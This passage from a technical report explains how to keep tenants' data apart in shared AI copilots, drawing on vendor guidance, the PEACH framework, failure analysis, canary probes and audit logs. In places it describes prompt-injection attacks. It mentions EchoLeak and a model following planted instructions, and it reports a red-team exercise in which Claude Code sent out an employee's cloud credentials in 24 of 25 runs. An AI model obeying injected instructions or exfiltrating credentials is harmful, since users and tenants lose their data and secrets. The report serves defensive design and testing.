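In one arrangement Microsoft describes, tenants share an Azure OpenAI resource but each has its own model deployment, with its own web address. Azure OpenAI doesn't control access to individual deployments, so the company building the copilot has to do so in its own code. Microsoft therefore advises against sharing a resource that contains fine-tuned models. Even a dedicated resource uses underlying models that Microsoft shares among its customers.

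Microsoft rates a fully shared deployment as the most complex to operate, but also recommends sharing because there are fewer deployments to manage. Both can be true, because the copilot's provider maintains fewer deployments but has to write more code to separate customers and track their usage.

### PEACH

Two pooled databases can differ greatly in how well they protect tenants from each other. Wiz's *Mitigate the risk of isolation escape with the PEACH framework* offers a way to judge that protection, based on what the company learned from flaws such as ChaosDB.

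A review starts with the interfaces that customers can reach. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* recommends considering how complex each interface is, whether tenants share it, what kind of boundary separates them, and how strong that boundary is. More complex interfaces are more likely to have flaws. A function that runs any SQL query is more complex than one that lists invoices by status, because it accepts an unlimited number of inputs rather than a handful.

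The reviewer then judges the strength of the boundary on five parameters, whose initials spell the name:

| Parameter | What PEACH requires | Example at the accounting company |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege hardening | Tenants and machines have minimal permissions | The orchestrator has no database login |
| Encryption hardening | Each tenant's data has its own key, wherever it is | Alder's backups and chat history use Alder's key |
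| Authentication hardening | Each tenant uses its own key to communicate with the systems that manage the service | Birch's key can't change Alder's settings |
| Connectivity hardening | Machines can't connect to each other unless the tenants involved approve | Alder's sandbox can't reach Birch's |
| Hygiene | The provider removes stray secrets, software and logs | Old logs contain no access tokens |

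If the boundary is weak, the provider can limit what customers can do, strengthen or replace the boundary, or duplicate the shared component. In CosmosEscape, one signing key worked for every account in every region. A separate key for each region would have left the flaw in place but confined the damage to one region at a time.

Encryption is hard to apply fully in a pooled index because the search has to compare decrypted embeddings. PEACH also covers only escapes from one tenant to another, so a copilot could do well on all five parameters and still be vulnerable to an attack like EchoLeak, which extracted data using the victim's own permissions.

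### Official guidance

Governments have published little about AI services that competing customers share. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, is about AI agents in general. It warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply, so it favours checking permissions at each call. It also recommends isolating agents from each other and denying them write access to logs.

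The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that reads payroll records. Vendors already sell copilots that read sensitive data, so the advice is most useful as a warning about what such a copilot may do unattended.

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists assistants and agents among the planned subjects. By October 20, 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but it listed no finished controls for assistants or agents. NIST renamed the project because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

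Cloud vendors have published more specific designs. Google Cloud's *Multi-tenant agentic AI system* gives each tenant its own cloud project, and a policy stops each tenant's agent from accessing the other projects. However, the tenants in this design are business units of one organisation, and the accounting company would need 5,000 projects to follow it. Google also recommends a separate MCP server in each tenant's project for sensitive data. Tenants can share a server for common tools if the server receives the user's identity and enforces that user's permissions.

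### The Alder and Birch copilot, redesigned

When Alder's bookkeeper asks about overdue invoices and late fees, the redesigned copilot works as follows:

1. The bookkeeper signs in and receives a signed token that identifies the bookkeeper and Alder. The server takes the tenant only from this token and ignores any tenant value from the browser or the model.
2. The orchestrator exchanges the token for one that works only at the invoice service and another that works only at document search. Both expire after ten minutes.
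3. The model chooses a function and supplies the status "overdue". No function lets it choose a tenant.
4. The invoice service checks its token and passes the tenant to the database separately from the query. The database returns rows through a view restricted to that tenant.
5. Document search checks its own token, searches only Alder's partition, and discards passages that the bookkeeper may not open.
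6. Each service labels its results with the tenant that owns them. The orchestrator compares the labels with the bookkeeper's original sign-in before anything enters the model's input. A mismatch stops the request and alerts an engineer.
7. The model answers from invoice 1043 and the Dunmore Timber contract. Any code it writes runs in a sandbox for that session, without credentials or a network connection.
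8. The web page displays the answer without loading outside images. The chat history and any cached answer go into storage for that user at Alder.

Microsoft recommends putting a service like the invoice service in front of every data store and barring other code from querying the stores directly. Engineers can then write, log and test the access rules in one place.

This design is harder to apply to tools that some model providers run on their own servers. Microsoft warns that a developer can't reliably attach a tenant's identity to the tools built into Azure OpenAI, such as its code interpreter, and recommends separate containers or tool settings for each tenant.

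### A pooled design in practice

AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* includes working sample code for a similar design, an assistant shared by many clinics and hospitals. The clinic's identity comes from the sign-in token, and each session runs in its own small virtual machine. A component called a token vending machine issues credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the names of the clinic and the user. The database rejects requests made with those credentials for another clinic's patient records.

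That is much better than one service credential shared by all clinics, but the sample policy needs changes before anyone copies it. It requires the agent to name a clinic when it requests credentials, but that clinic doesn't have to be the signed-in user's. An attacker who took over the agent's role could therefore request credentials for any clinic. The accounting company can prevent this by having the component that issues credentials check the user's token itself.

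The server that runs the agent's tools identifies the clinic from a header set by the agent's code. AWS considers the header trustworthy because the request also carries a valid sign-in, but it doesn't describe checking that the two match. That check was missing in the Entra ID flaw. Document search relies on application code to filter by clinic, so if the code leaves out the filter even once, it could expose other clinics' files.

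The application should verify any value that decides access, rather than rely on the model to supply it. Microsoft recommends this for tenant identifiers, but it should apply to other values too, such as the time of day. The cheaper tier blocks patient records outside business hours but relies on the agent to report the hour, so if the model reported 10 a.m. at midnight, the agent would get the records.

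Some component must still be able to issue credentials for every tenant, and at the accounting company this is the authorization server. The company can keep the server small, keep it away from customers' text and code, and prevent it from issuing a user's token without a valid sign-in. The Monday reminder agent gets its own account at Alder, with narrow permissions.

### When a control fails

The company can judge the design by assuming that each part fails while the rest keep working:

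| Failure | What still limits the damage | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a planted instruction | The bookkeeper's permissions and the blocked exits | Nothing to outsiders if the exits hold, otherwise whatever the bookkeeper may read |
| The invoice service accepts an expired token | The restricted view | The token owner's invoices, to anyone who has the old token |
| The restricted view lacks its tenant condition | The comparison of labels | Totals that include other tenants' invoices |
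| The orchestrator attaches a Birch user's token to Alder's question | The comparison with the original sign-in | Nothing |
| An attacker takes over the orchestrator | Short-lived tokens for separate services | Data of users who ask questions during the takeover |
| Code escapes from a sandbox | The absence of credentials | Files from other sessions on that machine |
| An accountant uploads Birch's lease to Alder's account | Nothing | The lease, to Alder's staff |
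| An attacker takes over the authorization server | Nothing | Every tenant's data |

A missing condition in the view can expose totals because the label check works only on individual rows. If the database adds up both tenants' overdue invoices, the total has no tenant label to check. The company should therefore have the invoice service calculate totals from rows it has already checked, even though this is slower.

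The label check is also useful because it compares the result with the original sign-in, whereas the invoice service and the view both take the tenant from the exchanged token. If that token is for the wrong tenant, the label check catches an error that the other two would miss. None of the checks catches the mislabelled lease, because they all rely on its label.

The orchestrator is still dangerous in the wrong hands. Suppose an attacker controls it for an hour, during which people at 300 of the 5,000 customers use the copilot. The attacker could read those people's data, so the takeover affects

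300 / 5,000 = 6% of customers

With the old service credential, it would have affected all of them. The difference shrinks the longer the takeover goes unnoticed.

### Marked records and probes

The company can test these controls by planting canaries, which are marked, invented records that should never appear in another customer's results. It might create six test tenants and give each an invoice from an imaginary supplier, a contract with an odd clause, a saved memory and a file in a sandbox. Testers then sign in to each tenant and try to retrieve the others' records. A program searches for these records in everything the copilot retrieves, as well as in its answers, because the model may receive a record without repeating it.

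Each tenant has to try to reach each of the others, because one may be in the pool and another in a silo. Six tenants make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. With the seven components in the first table and ten probes for each combination, the company needs

30 × 7 × 10 = 2,100 probes

It is better to test a copilot with test tenants that differ in ways that could affect isolation than to test every pair of real tenants. One test tenant could be tiny, another could have its own database, and a third could share an outside accountant with a fourth. With 5,000 real tenants, checking whether each one can see every other tenant's data would take almost 25 million tests, most of which would run the same code.

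Many of these tests don't need a model. A program can use Alder's test token to request Birch's marked invoice from the invoice service, and should get the same reply as for an invoice that doesn't exist. The company can run these tests after every software change. It can also replace the model with a program that calls every function with every kind of value the function accepts. If that program never gets a marked record from Birch, a prompt injection is unlikely to get one through those functions either.

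Some faults appear only when the system is busy. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 followed a spike in cancelled requests, and a tester asking one question at a time would have missed the fault. The company should run the tenants' probes at the same time, cancel some of them and force the servers to reuse connections. To test for leaks through key-value caches, it has to compare response times, because these leaks don't put another tenant's records in the answer.

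### Changes in permission

A copilot that passes these tests can still leak later if someone's access changes. In one test, a director removes the clerk's access to a marked payroll letter. The tester asks about the letter immediately and then every minute, and records when the copilot stops finding it. The company should repeat the test after an employee leaves, after a customer deletes a contract, and after engineers restore a backup, which could bring back old permissions.

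Customers do some of this testing themselves. In *How are we validating Rovo Agent data boundaries before production rollout?*, Prashanth (2026) asked other Atlassian customers how they tested the limits on Rovo's agents. Prashanth had restricted an agent to certain projects and asked it which ones it could access. The agent gave the correct list, but this is weak evidence that the restriction works, because an agent's description of its access may not match what its search can retrieve.

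Nathalia Carvalho, another customer, replied that her team asks the copilot for specific items outside the permitted projects, uses accounts with different permissions, and tests again after any change to projects or connections. The team also checks that permitted content still appears, since a copilot that finds nothing will pass every test for leaks.

### Alerts in the live system

Marked records can stay in the live system as alarms. Some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so after staff shared a working malicious prompt in an internal thread, the company put a marker there because an agent might pick the prompt up. Microsoft similarly suggests alerts for access to decoy documents.

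The company should also receive an alert whenever a result's tenant differs from the user's. There should never be a mismatch, so engineers don't have to choose a threshold, as they do for alerts about unusually large downloads. The alert should record both tenants and the item's identifier but not the item's contents, because including them would copy Birch's data into another log.

### What zero leaks can prove

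Suppose 300 probes find no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each probe has the same chance p of leaking, and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no leaks in n probes, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With Arceo and Narsing's gate switched on, none of 300 cross-tenant probes leaked in either configuration, so the upper bound for each is 3/300, or 1%. For the 90 probes with prompt injections, it is 3/90, or 3.3%. A tester would need 30,000 probes without a leak to lower the bound to 0.01%.

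The calculation suits events that vary from one attempt to the next, such as whether a model includes a tenant condition. It is less useful for ordinary code. If 300 differently worded questions all reach the same line of a filter, the tester has checked that line 300 times and may have missed another function that has no filter.

The rule is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who adapts. It applies to the average result of the probes the tester chose, whereas an attacker looks for one that works and repeats it. Suppose one wording in 100,000 always gets past a filter. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time.

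Anthropic's results show how much an attack's success can depend on the prompt. On a public test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt. Repetition alone could explain that increase, since 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a malicious prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials.

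The cases aren't directly comparable because the employee entered the malicious prompt, which gave Claude little reason to distrust it. Still, the average failure rate can be low even when one particular prompt almost always works. A test report should therefore include how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, and whether they could see each result before trying again. To test the boundary between tenants, it is more useful to assume that the attacker already controls the model than to estimate how often the model resists attacks.

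### What a customer can check

Alder can't inspect the accounting company's database or run probes against Birch. If the contract allows, it could create two accounts of its own, plant marked records in one, and search for them from the other. This test would catch a badly broken filter, but not a fault that affects only older or larger tenants.

Audit logs give Alder a partial record of what a copilot did. Microsoft says its audit records for Copilot list who asked, when and where, and which files or other resources Copilot used. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains an identifier for the conversation but not its text. A separate tool tries to retrieve the text. Prashanth found that Rovo logged events such as the start of a chat, but could not find which sources an agent had searched.

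Logs can also be incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a 2025 flaw that left Copilot's logs incomplete. Microsoft knew about the flaw for months before fixing it, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. A customer can check for such gaps by performing a known action and looking for its log entry.

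If a copilot shows Alder's invoices to someone at Birch, the request is recorded in Birch's log, so even a complete log of Alder's users wouldn't show the leak. The provider should record who owns each item and who received it, and notify the owner if the recipient belongs to a different tenant. Customers could reasonably ask for this before buying.

Independent tests can cover parts of the system that customers can't reach. Alder should ask whether the testers had accounts in several tenants, which shared components they tested, and whether they repeated the tests after major changes. A statement that testers "found no critical issues" doesn't include this information. Wiz designed PEACH partly so that providers could describe their isolation without revealing sensitive details of their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers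 (OSP)* (2026) provides another set of controls for companies that run AI platforms, and a customer could ask which ones the provider has implemented.

The contract can require prompt and specific notice of incidents. Asana took 12 days to notify customers of its MCP bug, and Drift's customers waited six days to learn why they had to reconnect it. A useful clause would set a deadline in hours and require the provider to identify whose data was at risk, who could have received it and when. It should apply even when the customer has no fix to install.

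Alder could also ask for a list of the components it shares with other customers, a minimum period for keeping logs, and deletion of embeddings and cached answers along with the original files. A large customer may be able to negotiate its own database or supply its own model account, which Microsoft describes as an option for Azure OpenAI. A small customer probably has to accept the standard terms, but it can leave payroll data out of the copilot until the provider answers its questions.
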